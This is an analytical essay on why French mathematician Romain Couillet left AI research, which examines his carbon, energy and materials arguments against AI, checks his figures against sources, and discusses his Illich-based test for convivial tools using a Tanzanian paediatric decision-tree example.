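# Why Romain Couillet turned away from AI research

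## Who Romain Couillet is and how he left machine learning

Romain Couillet is a French applied mathematician and a full professor at Université Grenoble Alpes. His field was random matrix theory, the mathematics of large tables of random numbers, which he used first to study wireless networks and later to predict how learning algorithms behave on large datasets. In 2021 he decided to stop doing research in applied mathematics. Since then he has argued publicly that nobody can justify AI research on a planet with limited energy, materials and capacity to absorb carbon. Much of the record of this change comes from his own account, but readers can check the order of events against dated papers, prizes and a seminar notice.

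### From wireless networks to machine learning

According to his Grenoble homepage, *Romain Couillet*, Couillet developed algorithms at ST-Ericsson, a mobile phone chip company, from 2007 to 2010 while preparing a doctorate at Supélec, an engineering school near Paris. The school, which later became CentraleSupélec, then hired him. His first book, *Random Matrix Methods for Wireless Communications*, written with his doctoral supervisor Mérouane Debbah, came out in 2011. In January 2013, little more than two years after he finished his doctorate, the CNRS, France's national research organisation, gave him its bronze medal, a prize for researchers roughly five to ten years past theirs. He became a full professor in January 2016.

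Machine learning came in gradually. According to *Courses*, an undated list of his teaching, he has taught a master's course on random matrices and machine learning since 2014. The publication list that Couillet keeps has a first paper at ICML, one of the field's main conferences, in 2016. He took a data science chair in Grenoble in April 2018 and a larger one in June 2019, at MIAI, the Grenoble institute for AI research, which runs on public and private money. (In a column of late 2025, *Le cancer de l’intelligence artificielle*, he put its funding over five years at about a hundred million euros.)

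The second chair was called "LargeDATA". MIAI's *Large Dimensional Statistics for AI* describes it as a theoretical chair with two work packages on random matrix theory and statistical physics for machine learning, and a third to apply the results to real data. Its long-term ambition was "a leading core-AI position" within the institute. In mid-2019, Couillet was therefore working near the centre of the research he would later want to stop.

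### What the theory predicts

Much of the intuition behind learning algorithms comes from problems with few measurements and many examples. Random matrix theory deals with the case where both numbers are large, and the intuition often fails there.

Suppose a researcher takes 100 measurements from each of 400 people, and the measurements are pure noise, independent of one another and each with a variance of 1. A common first step is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the combinations of measurements along which people differ most. The computer builds a 100-by-100 table of covariances and computes its eigenvalues, each of which is the variance along one combination. The true variance is 1 for every combination, so with 400 people one might expect the computed values to be close to 1.

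The eigenvalues spread out by an amount that depends on the ratio of measurements to people, here c = 100/400 = 1/4. Under a standard result, the Marchenko–Pastur law, they range between (1 − √c)² and (1 + √c)², or 0.25 and 2.25. The strongest combination therefore seems to vary nine times as much as the weakest, although the data contain no structure. A bigger study has the same problem if the number of measurements grows in proportion. For example, 25,000 measurements on 100,000 people give the same spread.

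The error is predictable, so the analyst can correct for it. A combination whose true variance exceeds 1 + √c, or 1.5 in this example, produces an eigenvalue outside the predicted band, and the analyst can treat it as real. A weaker pattern produces no eigenvalue outside the band, so PCA will miss it.

Couillet and his co-authors worked out results of this kind for a series of learning methods, including some that sort data into groups and some that learn from a few labelled examples. They also extended this work towards deep neural networks, which are programs with many layers of adjustable numbers that engineers tune on data, and the technique behind most AI since 2012. The theory is most exact for simpler methods. In 2021, he and two colleagues suggested leaving deep learning aside and keeping some of these simpler methods, such as support vector machines and echo-state networks.

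### Puncturing

From 2020 onwards, several titles on his publication list concern the resources that computing uses. They include a 2020 workshop paper on the trade-off between performance and complexity, and "Two-way kernel matrix puncturing: towards resource-efficient PCA and spectral clustering", which he wrote with Florent Chatelain and Nicolas Le Bihan for ICML 2021.

A kernel matrix is a table of similarity scores, one for each pair of items. For 10,000 images it has 100 million entries. Spectral clustering sorts the images into groups by computing the table's leading eigenvector. To make two groups, it puts images with positive entries in the eigenvector in one group and those with negative entries in the other. Puncturing deletes entries at random by setting each one to zero with a fixed probability. The two-way version does this to both the raw data and the similarity table. The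 computer never has to calculate or store the deleted scores.

Random deletion weakens the group pattern more than the noise. If the computer keeps a fraction ε of the entries, the pattern shrinks to ε times its original size, while the noise shrinks only to about √ε times. The pattern can still remain visible if it was far above the noise to begin with.

A simplified case gives an idea of the sizes. Take 10,000 images in two equal groups. Let the scores average 0.1 within a group and −0.1 between groups, with independent noise of standard deviation 1 on every score:

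| Share of entries kept | Strength of the group pattern | Strength needed for detection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 100 | Practically no errors |
| 1 in 10 | 100 | about 32 | About 14 images in 10,000 in the wrong group |
| 1 in 200 | 5 | about 7 | Groups invisible |

No single score is informative here, since the noise is ten times the signal. Even so, the computer can throw away nine tenths of the table and still place nearly every image correctly. Past a certain point the method fails abruptly, and the theory locates that point in advance. (Real similarity scores are not independent of one another, so the full calculation is longer.)

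Applied mathematicians often look for algorithms that need less computation without any ecological motive, so the titles alone cannot show whether this work was a step towards Couillet's departure. A seminar of 6 October 2021 provides better evidence. In the abstract, *Random matrices could steer the dangerous path taken by AI*, Couillet (2021) proposed that random matrices "could help AI engage in the future economic degrowth", meaning a deliberate shrinking of the economy. He then called such solutions "only temporary", given how close he thought collapse was, and asked for far more drastic change in research and industry. He did not mention puncturing by name there, but it fits the description. The title of a 2022 conference paper he co-signed explicitly connects the mathematics to the environment with the phrase "in service of ML footprint".

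He soon abandoned that position. In *Aux IArmes citoyens !*, a column probably from 2025, he listed "frugal AI" as an oxymoron, along with "fair machine learning", on which he had begun a master's course in 2020.

### Dating the change

No document supports a turn as early as 2019. He took the MIAI chair that year, and his publication list has sixteen conference papers from 2019, all technical. The list also has no critical texts from 2020, the year he added an introductory course on supervised learning (machine learning from labelled examples). He may well have had private doubts by then.

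In the earliest critical text, the 2021 paper *L’intelligence artificielle peut-elle devenir un outil convivial*, Couillet, Amblard and Trystram asked whether AI could become a tool that serves people without making them dependent, or whether research on it should stop at once. They cite a preprint from April 2021, so they finished the paper no earlier than that spring. Couillet was still working in the field he was criticising, as the author note presents him as a specialist in applied mathematics, particularly machine learning, and as holder of the LargeDATA chair.

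In September 2021 he moved to a professorship at Grenoble on "AI and society". (His biography gives 2020 as the year he left CentraleSupélec, but a news item on the same homepage dates the move to September 2021.) In October he gave the seminar on degrowth and received the Glavieux prize from two engineering societies, the IEEE and the SEE, for his work on random matrices for machine learning. His biography gives 2021 as the year of the decision.

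Couillet's reasons for leaving are harder to establish than the date. He and his colleagues wrote in 2021 that many people in AI research and industry admitted to a "dissonance cognitive" (cognitive dissonance) over the loss of meaning in their work and the ecological harm it did. They did not say whether Couillet was one of these people, but he probably was. They also recalled Alexandre Grothendieck, the Fields medallist who gave up scientific research in the 1970s because he thought it empty and dangerous. Judging by their titles, Couillet's more personal accounts are an interview with the radio station France Bleu Isère on 9 January 2022, "Mon entrée en résilience" ("My entry into resilience", 2022) and "Mon voyage sur Terre" ("My journey on Earth", July 2023). All three date from after the decision, so hindsight may have shaped them.

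### What he gave up and what he kept

Two accounts of Couillet's decision differ, though the wording around it is almost the same. On his homepage, Couillet writes that he decided "to stop working in applied mathematics" and to redesign research and teaching for a post-industrial era. His author profile at The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, describes a milder decision to redesign research in applied mathematics and computer science.

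At first, his publications fit the milder version. For the 2022 meeting of GRETSI, the French signal processing conference, he lists six technical papers and three on ecological themes, including one on whether signal processing itself could become "convivial". For the 2023 meeting he lists two papers of his own, one on why and how to dismantle digital technology and the other on its social effects. By then he was filing his machine learning work under "Former Publications".

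His name nevertheless kept appearing on machine learning papers. ML Anthology's *Couillet, Romain* lists papers from 2022, 2023 and 2025, and the CSAuthors bibliography, *Romain Couillet*, adds journal papers from 2024 and 2025. Some of this is old work that came out late, so publication dates don't reliably show when he stopped doing the mathematics. A paper on multi-task learning that he and two co-authors had submitted to a 2022 conference appeared at ICML in 2023, and another that he had listed as a 2022 conference submission wasn't published in a journal until 2025.

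A 2025 paper on tensors, which are tables with more than two dimensions, doesn't fit that explanation because it has no obvious forerunner on his list. Its first author, Hugo Lebeau, had already published with Couillet in 2022. One of Couillet's doctoral students in random matrix theory, who had started in 2018, defended his thesis in February 2023. Couillet has therefore published some machine learning research since 2021, but most likely he saw existing students and collaborations through and started little or nothing new of his own in the field.

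Cambridge University Press published Couillet's textbook *Random Matrix Methods for Machine Learning*, the standard account of his old subject, in 2022, after he had already turned against pursuing it. He wrote it with Zhenyu Liao, who completed a doctorate under him in 2019, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Romain Couillet*. The publication list on his homepage runs to July 2023 but still gives the 2011 volume as his only book.

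He kept his professorship and continued to teach. He says he still teaches a course on scientific communication to doctoral students every year, as he has since 2012. In *Éléphants numériques et tours d’ivoire*, a column about events of January 2026, he describes a 36-hour course for about 30 students on digital de-escalation, the deliberate reduction of society's use of and dependence on digital technology. He also stayed in the Grenoble computer science laboratory, though by then he was outside any research team. His homepage gives a start date for the LargeDATA chair but no end date, and it is unclear what became of the chair after 2021.

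### His public texts

The main texts, in order of date where they have one, are these:

- 2021: the paper with Pierre-Olivier Amblard and Denis Trystram on whether AI can become a convivial tool, which they prepared for Archipel 2022, a conference on systemic risks.
- 2022: Couillet, Trystram and Ménissier, in *The Submerged Part of the AI-Ceberg*, took the energy argument to the readers of IEEE Signal Processing Magazine. The same three authors wrote a French article on the theme for The Conversation.
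- Undated: the slides of a talk in English, by Couillet, in *AI faces planetary limits*. They share a medical example from Tanzania and a figure on the growth of computing with the 2021 paper, so the talk may date from about the same time.
- From 2022: columns in the Grenoble newspaper Le Postillon, under the heading "Quand on relève la tête du « guidon connecté »", a play on the French expression for having one's head down over the handlebars. They include *Les STIP-Tease indécents de l’INRIA*, an undated attack on the start-up projects of France's national computer science institute, and the three columns from 2025 and 2026 already named. A doctoral student, not Couillet, wrote the piece filed as episode 11bis.
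- 2026: two essays on the university's refusal to let his doctoral student Achille Baucher defend a thesis. Couillet (2026), in *Lisez la thèse !*, dated his text 20 June. The other, *Science sans Bon Sens n’est que mort assurée*, has no date.

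## His argument from carbon, energy and materials

In their 2021 paper, Couillet and colleagues argued that emissions must fall by 5 to 7% a year, while the footprint of digital technology grows by 6 to 9% a year and that of AI grows faster still. They added that further improvements to deep neural networks require ever more computing, and that the environmental uses of AI don't make up for its footprint. They concluded that it is hard to justify developing more expert knowledge, particularly on deep neural networks and the hardware that runs them. In the 2022 magazine article, Couillet and colleagues described the same conflict between AI's "exploding energy demand" and the need to use less energy. Most of the figures come from other people's work, and some differ from those in the original sources.

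### How fast emissions must fall

The 5 to 7% comes from a 2017 study by the Shift Project, a French think tank on energy and climate. Couillet made the same point with a carbon budget in his talk on planetary limits, his phrase for the bounds that climate, energy and materials set on human activity. A carbon budget is the total CO2 that people can still emit while keeping warming below a given level. Couillet put it at 1,000 gigatonnes (Gt, or billion tonnes) for 2°C and world emissions at 40 Gt a year, a rate at which the budget would last 25 years.

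The answer depends on when the 25 years begin. His slide attributes the number to "IPCC (2011)", the UN's climate science panel. It matches a budget in the panel's 2014 Fifth Assessment Report, which counts from 2011 and gives about a two-in-three chance of staying below 2°C. By 2021 the world had emitted about 400 Gt of that budget, leaving 15 years. But climate scientists have since revised the budget upwards. In its 2025 update, the Global Carbon Project, an international research group, estimated that 1,055 Gt remained from the start of 2026 for an even chance of staying below 2°C. At current emissions of about 42 Gt a year, that again gives 25 years. For an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, it estimated 170 Gt, or four years.

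A carbon budget also implies a rate of decline. If emissions fall by the same percentage every year, total future emissions equal this year's emissions divided by that percentage. For example, 40 Gt falling by 6% a year gives 40/0.06, or about 670 Gt. Couillet's range of 5 to 7% therefore fits a budget of roughly 570 to 800 Gt, which is close to what remained in 2021 on the older count. With the newer figures, a fall of 4% a year would be enough for an even chance of limiting warming to 2°C, and better odds would need a steeper fall. Couillet's range is reasonable for 2°C, the target he chose, but far too low for 1.5°C, which would require a fall of about 25% a year.

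More disputably, Couillet and colleagues treated a fall in fossil energy use as roughly equivalent to a contraction of the economy. Countries can also replace fossil fuels with other energy. Evans (2026) reported in the climate publication Carbon Brief that the International Energy Agency finds this year's oil and gas shock, which it ranks as the largest energy shock in history, is speeding up electrification.

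### A growing sector in a shrinking total

The 6 to 9% growth rate also comes from The Shift Project, in a 2019 report. If the digital sector's emissions grow by 8% a year while total emissions fall by 6% a year, the sector's share of the total grows by a factor of 1.08/0.94, or about 1.149, each year. Over ten years, the share almost exactly quadruples.

For a starting point, *Les principaux défis à relever pour favoriser la performance environnementale de l'IA* (2025), a position paper for the Paris AI summit, puts digital technology at about 3% of world greenhouse gas emissions. With total emissions set at 100, the sums come out as follows:

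| | Start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All emissions | 100 | 54 | 29 |
| Digital technology | 3 | 6.5 | 14 |
| Everything else | 97 | 47 | 15 |
| Digital share | 3% | 12% | 48% |

In the first decade, the growth of digital technology would place a modest extra burden on other sectors, which would have to cut emissions by 6.9% a year instead of 6%. In the second decade, they would have to cut nearly 11% a year. But a carbon budget doesn't require every sector to shrink at the same pace. A government could reasonably let one grow if it valued what that sector produced, so whether AI justifies the extra cuts elsewhere depends on its benefits.

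In 2021 there was good evidence against the assumption of steady growth, at least for data centres. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), mostly Google staff, noted that the energy use of the world's data centres had risen by only 6% since 2010, while computing capacity had risen by 550%. They wrote that the "long-feared explosion" had not happened.

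Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (Enlit World, April 2026). The International Energy Agency's November 2026 outlook projects that they will use 1,000 TWh by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase, according to *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, November 2026). At that rate, electricity use would grow by more than 15% a year, and emissions per kilowatt-hour would have to fall by over 13% a year just to keep total emissions level. Data centres are only part of the digital sector, which also includes networks and devices, so these figures are not a direct test of the 6 to 9%. They do make Couillet's claim about the direction of the trend much stronger than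 it was when he made it.

### How fast AI's computing grows

For AI itself, Couillet and colleagues cited a finding that the computing needed to train a network doubles every 3.4 months. They gave this as growth of 200% a year, which understates their own evidence. Growth of 200% is a tripling, whereas doubling every 3.4 months means about 3.5 doublings a year, or about 11.5 times as much computing. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the analysis they cited under its better-known name, "AI and Compute", gives roughly a factor of 10 each year.

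That evidence was narrow because OpenAI counted only the computing used in the largest individual training runs from 2012 onwards, not electricity use or AI's total computing. The trend has also slowed. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

Even that may be too high. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates for Anthropic's models have typically been too high, and that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10²³. These models therefore took at most about 320 times as many operations as GPT-3 did six years earlier. Under OpenAI's old trend, the increase would have been more than two million-fold.

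Companies have bought many more chips, so slower growth in single training runs has not held back total computing power. Epoch AI finds that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Electricity use is growing too. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, the power drawn by OpenAI's computers triples each year, which happens to match the 200% growth in the 2021 paper.

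### The cost of training one network

Couillet and colleagues gave the example of a single network that took 1.3 million kilowatt-hours to train. They put the cost at about €130,000, based on French electricity prices, and the emissions at 500 tonnes of CO2 equivalent.

The network is GPT-3, whose training Patterson and colleagues estimated to have used 1,287,000 kilowatt-hours and emitted 552 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. They had no figure for the electricity at the data centre that OpenAI used, so they applied the US average of 0.429 kg per kilowatt-hour. France's grid is mostly nuclear and emits very roughly 0.05 kg per kilowatt-hour, so the same training run there would have emitted about 65 tonnes, or about an eighth as much. The 2021 paper therefore combines a French electricity price with emissions calculated for the American grid.

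The example's larger weakness is that it counts only training, which is a small part of the energy AI uses. Correcting this would strengthen Couillet's conclusion. Patterson and colleagues cited industry estimates that 80 to 90% of the computing goes on running finished models for users. They also left out the manufacture of the machines. The electricity that data centres used in 2025 was enough to train GPT-3 about 377,000 times, so judging AI's footprint by one training run would badly underestimate it.

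A comparison with the human brain is less helpful, because it doesn't show whether a neural network or a brain uses less energy for a given piece of work. The 2021 paper calls the energy needs of neural networks incommensurable with those of the brain, which uses a fifth of the 2 to 5 kilowatt-hours that a person eats each day. In *IA et limites finies*, a talk to other researchers, Puigt (2024) compared the energy used to train GPT-3 with the brain's 12 kilowatt-hours a month, a figure from Couillet's 2022 work. On those figures, the training used as much energy as one brain would in nearly 9,000 years, or as the brains of about 450 people use up to the age of 20. But a trained network, unlike a person, can serve any number of users at once.

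### Diminishing returns

The claim that deep learning needs rapidly increasing amounts of computing comes from Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. They collected 1,058 research papers and compared the error rates of published models with the amount of computing the models used. On ImageNet, a standard test in which a program names the object in a photograph, the computing grew as the ninth power of performance. Halving the error doubles the performance, so it takes 2⁹, or 512, times as much computing. Couillet and his co-authors rounded this to 500 and described deep learning as reaching "une saturation".

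They presented an uncertain estimate for one task as a general rule. The 95% confidence interval for the power runs from 7 to 13.9, so halving the error could take anywhere from 128 to about 15,000 times as much computing. The power for question answering was 7.7, which means about 210 times as much. Thompson and colleagues found powers of around 50 for object detection and two language tasks, which would make further progress by this route practically impossible. Their theoretical argument is that the power can't go below 4, which still means 16 times the computing for half the error.

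All these figures describe progress through computing alone. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of performance, and Thompson and colleagues estimated that three years of such improvements had the same effect as a tenfold increase in computing. Recent estimates are much higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (December 2025) estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate applied here, better algorithms alone would match the effect of a 512-fold increase in computing in about three and a half years. Kaplan attributes most of the recent improvement in models' capabilities to better algorithms, though he still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

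AI progress has not hit the expected wall. In 2021 Couillet and his co-authors described AI's feats as confined to vision, some language operations and games. AI systems now do long pieces of skilled work on their own. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on an index of many tests grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before. Of the premises in Couillet's argument, the expected wall has held up worst. It had made AI look like a poor investment even by AI's own standards, so his case now depends more on what society gets in return for the energy.

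### AI as an environmental tool

Couillet and colleagues acknowledged that AI has environmental uses, such as monitoring biodiversity and processing ecological data, but considered these by-products of investment made for other purposes. They compared several studies and identified message filtering, advertising, commercial uses and surveillance as the largest applications by volume. They called the net environmental benefit strongly negative but offered no calculation, and they admitted that few researchers had examined how people use AI.

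The opposing case has since become more detailed. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Responsible AI can help science tackle the planetary crises* presents a report of November 2025 by more than 30 experts, who reviewed 8,500 scientific papers. They argue that AI can find hidden patterns in environmental data, model risks more accurately and help detect tipping points in the climate. They regard its responsible use in this research as an opportunity the world can't afford to miss. They also found that current work neglects the most vulnerable regions, and that AI's own footprint needs attention. (Google's charitable arm paid for part of the work, and a Google DeepMind employee contributed to two chapters.)

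A review of this kind shows that scientists find AI useful, but not that emissions fall as a result, let alone by more than AI adds. Couillet's opponents, like Couillet, therefore have no figure for AI's net effect on emissions. AI can do a wider range of things than it could in 2021, which makes large benefits more plausible, along with larger uses of every other kind.

Much environmental work may not need the largest systems. The position paper for the Paris summit, *Les principaux défis à relever pour favoriser la performance environnementale de l'IA*, recommends smaller, specialised models as the most likely way to reconcile innovation with environmental protection, though its contributors consider it unrealistic to do without AI altogether. Couillet's view of the tools themselves was similar in 2021. He and his co-authors wanted to keep networks that engineers had already trained and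 that ran on light hardware, but they objected to developing ever more powerful ones.

### Efficiency and the rebound effect

In his talk, Couillet listed "more efficiency" as an option but dismissed it as a "fateful illusion". He had worked on making AI more efficient himself, for example through puncturing. Patterson and colleagues calculated that the choice of network, data centre and processor could cut a model's carbon footprint by a factor of up to 100 to 1,000.

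Such a dismissal usually rests on the rebound effect, in which efficiency makes something cheaper and people tend to use more of it. Suppose a new chip halves the energy per query. If people make the same number of queries, energy use falls by half. If they make 50% more, it falls by only a quarter, because the rebound cancels half the saving. If they make more than twice as many, energy use rises, which economists call backfire or the Jevons paradox. Efficiency is an illusion in Couillet's sense only in this last case.

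Studies of whole economies suggest a large rebound but do not clearly show backfire. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the research and concluded that rebound may cancel more than half of the expected savings, which could still leave a substantial part.

For AI the evidence is indirect. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the amount of work that the world's chips could do for AI agents grew 4.6-fold between roughly November 2025 and November 2026, while their computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing did about 1.8 times as much, and companies still added far more units. According to a May 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, demand for AI output is growing much faster than supply. Couillet is right that efficiency has not reduced the total. But cheaper computing is only one possible reason for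 the growth, since people also want more from AI because it can do more. These figures don't show how much energy the industry would have used without the gains. Data centres in the 2010s also increased their capacity by 550% with hardly any extra energy, which is a counterexample to the idea that efficiency never helps.

### Collapse, metals and mining

Couillet's argument also includes limits other than carbon. In the same talk he showed a graph from World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*, which Donella Meadows and colleagues at MIT published in 1972. World3 simulates population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources from 1900 to 2100, calculating each step from the one before. In the reference run, the economy grows until the remaining resources become expensive to extract. Industry must then put so much of its capital into extraction that it can't replace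 its worn-out machinery. Industrial output falls, followed by food production and population.

Couillet labelled his graph "Business as usual" and attributed the collapse mainly to pollution: producing goods and services pollutes, fighting the pollution takes resources, and production, food and population then collapse. He called this "scenario 0", but in the 30-year update he cited, the reference run is Scenario 1 and Scenario 0 is a run without physical limits. The model matters to his case because it makes a sharp fall in available energy look likely whatever governments do about the climate. If that is right, even AI that ran on clean electricity would be a risk, since people would come to depend on a technology they could not keep running.

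World3 is too coarse to support much of his argument. It treats the world as a single region, combines all fuels and metals into one stock, and does not represent computing. Its makers offered the runs as scenarios, not forecasts. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, compared several of them with recent data and found that two matched most closely, one that ends in collapse and one in which technology prevents it. Growth stops within decades in both, but the data could not yet distinguish between them.

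Couillet gave no numbers on metals or mining in either the 2021 paper or the talk. The paper mentions minerals once, as something that low-tech societies would use sparingly. In the talk, he remarked that the tablets in a medical project in Tanzania contain "rare metals" from mines where other children work. That is a moral objection to how companies obtain the metals, and it would apply to any electronic device. To show that materials limit AI in particular, he would need to say which metals its hardware uses, in what amounts, and how those amounts compare with what mines and recycling can supply.

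## Should AI research stop? His test for tools and the duty of researchers

Whether AI is worth the energy and carbon it uses depends on what it does for people. To judge that, Couillet borrowed a test from Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born social critic who published *Tools for Conviviality* in 1973. Illich used the word "tool" broadly, for goods, services and institutions as well as devices. In his talk on planetary limits, Couillet gave three conditions that a "convivial" tool must meet:

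- It extends what its user can do.
- It remains a means and does not become a need.
- It does not create inequalities of access.

In their 2021 paper, Couillet and colleagues linked these conditions to resilience, by which Couillet means a society's ability to cope with a sharp fall in available energy. They argued that dependence and inequality weaken resilience. They ruled out any technology that helps one community while damaging another's living space.

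### The bicycle, the car and AI

In the talk, Couillet applied the test to the bicycle and the car, and then to AI:

| | Bicycle | Car | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extends its user | Yes, more places are within reach | Yes, more places are within reach | Machines decide quickly, but people lose know-how and power to act |
| Remains a means | Yes, owners can repair it and it needs no outside energy | No, people come to depend on oil | No, people come to depend on machines and oil |
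| Open to all | Yes, it is cheap | No, it is expensive and harms the planet | No verdict |

He estimated that carrying one person 100 km takes 2 kilowatt-hours by bicycle and 80 by car. The car figure fits a petrol car that burns about nine litres over that distance with only the driver inside. It falls to about 20 per person if the car carries four people, or if it is electric and carries only the driver, which reduces the gap from a factor of 40 to about ten. The bicycle still passes the test more easily, mainly because a cyclist whose bicycle breaks can walk.

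Couillet's verdict on AI is less well supported, since he gave no evidence in the talk that AI reduces people's know-how. He later described a case from his own teaching in *Le grand remplacement des profs*, a column from spring 2026. A student in his programming class began to type the name of a function, and an AI assistant wrote the whole function before he had finished the word. The assistant was on by default, and the student had to ask ChatGPT how to get rid of it. Other students saw classmates finish early with AI and started using it too. According to Couillet, attendance dropped from 20 to 5 after a week, and to 2 by late April.

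This is a teacher's account of one optional class, and he didn't measure what the students learned. But it illustrates how a tool can become a need, because each student who used AI made it harder for the others to work without it.

### Radical monopoly

Illich called the end of that process a "radical monopoly". Cars have one once shops, schools and jobs are so far apart that people can't live without a car, whichever make they buy. In an ordinary monopoly, a single car maker has no competitors.

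In their 2022 magazine article, Couillet and colleagues argued that deep learning had imposed "a form of radical monopoly on scientific domains". Free software such as Google's TensorFlow let engineers use deep neural networks without understanding them. The networks then displaced older methods, especially in computer vision and language processing, and calls for projects, conferences and job offers followed. In their view, deep learning had changed the norms by which scientists produce and share knowledge.

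*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) independently supports part of this claim. Koch and Peterson used interviews and computational analyses to trace how AI research came to concentrate on ever-larger deep learning models. They credit this approach with "incredible achievements" but find that it kept the field from overcoming old problems with explainability, ethical harms and environmental efficiency. Couillet's claim also extends to engineering and the life sciences, which their history does not cover.

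A monoculture is also weaker than a radical monopoly, because people may still be able to leave it. Couillet's puncturing paper and Glavieux prize, both from 2021, show that researchers could still succeed without building deep networks. Young researchers may have less choice. In *Le cancer de l'intelligence artificielle*, he describes a doctoral student who wanted to work on health but found funding only for topics involving AI. She told him, "I work with AI but I hate it !" If her case is typical, the term "radical monopoly" fits, but he offers no figures on funding.

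### Why the line moves

Couillet and his 2021 co-authors used the term "ligne rouge" (red line) for the limit that a tool must not cross. They thought this limit depends on time and place. A tool may be acceptable where resources are plentiful and its impact is small, but unacceptable elsewhere or later.

A clinic that relies on a tablet loses little by doing so while the power rarely fails. If the supply drops to two hours a day, the same reliance leaves patients without care, although the tablet has not changed. The authors expected energy use to fall sharply, so they concluded that the range of acceptable tools, including acceptable AI research, is shrinking.

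The same reasoning would allow more technology if clean electricity became cheap and reliable. Couillet's test therefore depends on his forecast of scarcity to settle whether AI research should stop, and the World3 model is weak evidence for that forecast.

### The decision tree from Tanzania

Couillet and colleagues did think some AI could pass. Their main example came from the team of Valérie d'Acremont, a physician and epidemiologist at the University of Lausanne who specialises in infectious and tropical diseases. In his talk, Couillet told the story in three steps:

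1. Very sick children come to dispensaries that have no qualified doctor, and many die.
2. The team collects local data, and learning algorithms turn them into a decision tree, a series of simple questions that leads to a diagnosis. Staff follow the tree on a tablet and mortality is low, but the tablet is useless without electricity.
3. The team transfers the tree to paper. Mortality stays low and the staff no longer need electricity.

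According to the 2021 paper, the team compared several algorithms and kept the one that was easiest to explain. Neural networks did no better and were too hard to interpret. The paper's source was a recorded talk by d'Acremont.

The team's published studies support some of this. The closest match is *Predictive value of clinical and laboratory features for the main febrile diseases* (De Santis, Kilowoko and colleagues, 2017), which examined 1,005 Tanzanian children with fever and used a standard method for learning decision trees. The computer looks for the question that best separates children with a given disease from the rest, uses it to split the children into two groups, and repeats the search within each group. The researchers limited the trees to four levels.

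The tree for malaria used temperature, recent travel, jaundice and an enlarged liver. It detected 84 of the 105 malaria cases (80%) and correctly cleared 64% of the 900 children without malaria. It wrongly flagged the other 324, so only about one flagged child in five had the disease. The tree for bacterial disease missed more than half the cases. De Santis and colleagues used the trees to find useful combinations of signs and did not intend them as ready-made guidelines.

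The team then used the results in ALMANACH, a set of rules for treating sick children. *Managing the Sick Child in the Era of Declining Malaria Transmission* describes how ALMANACH's designers started from the World Health Organization's guidelines and revised them with literature reviews and the predictors from the fever study. Experts, with some help from a learning algorithm, therefore wrote the tree that clinics used.

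A trial comparing the paper and smartphone versions of ALMANACH is the best available test of Couillet's third step. *Behavioural interventions to address rational use of antibiotics in outpatient settings* summarises the trial, in which Rambaud-Althaus and colleagues divided nine Tanzanian health facilities between paper, smartphone and usual care. Paper did as well as the phone at reducing inappropriate antibiotic prescriptions, which fell from 70% under usual care to 26% with paper and 25% with smartphones. But *Community health worker-based mobile health (mHealth) approaches for improving management* reports that staff in the same trial checked 74% of children for danger signs with the electronic version and only 41% with paper. If staff miss a danger sign, a child who needs a hospital may be sent home. Both comparisons are imprecise because each group had only three facilities.

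### What the tablets added

The team's later systems were digital. *A novel electronic algorithm using host biomarker point-of-care tests* (Keitel, Kagoro and colleagues, 2017) compared the electronic ALMANACH with ePOCT, an Android tool that also used blood tests and an oxygen sensor. Among about 3,200 children, treatment failed in 2.3% of cases with ePOCT and 4.1% with ALMANACH, and the antibiotic prescription rate was 11.5% with ePOCT and 29.7% with ALMANACH. The designers drew the rules from a literature review. They chose an electronic format because it could handle more data and more complex calculations without making the consultation harder.

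Its successor, ePOCT+, needed still more equipment. For a trial in 40 Tanzanian health facilities, Tan, Kavishe and colleagues supplied tablets, routers, local servers and internet access, with batteries or solar panels where necessary (*A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care*, 2023). Clinicians prescribed antibiotics in 23.2% of consultations with ePOCT+ and 70.1% under usual care, and children recovered about equally well in both groups.

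These trials confirm that the tools work without doctors, since most users were nurses and clinical officers, who train for two to three years after secondary school. The trials do not confirm Couillet's account of mortality, because in the ePOCT+ trial, which had more than 14,000 children in each group, 9 children died within a week in one group and 11 in the other, and the difference was not significant.

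It is unclear where Couillet's paper tree came from. D'Acremont's slides from December 2021, *Algorithmes cliniques d'aide à la décision*, presented a paper version of an algorithm for treating children at community level, but it came from Senegal. Couillet may have combined the Tanzanian research with this Senegalese tool, or he may have meant the paper version of ALMANACH. A trial in 32 Rwandan health centres, *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing*, still used an app, so the team's work did not end with paper.

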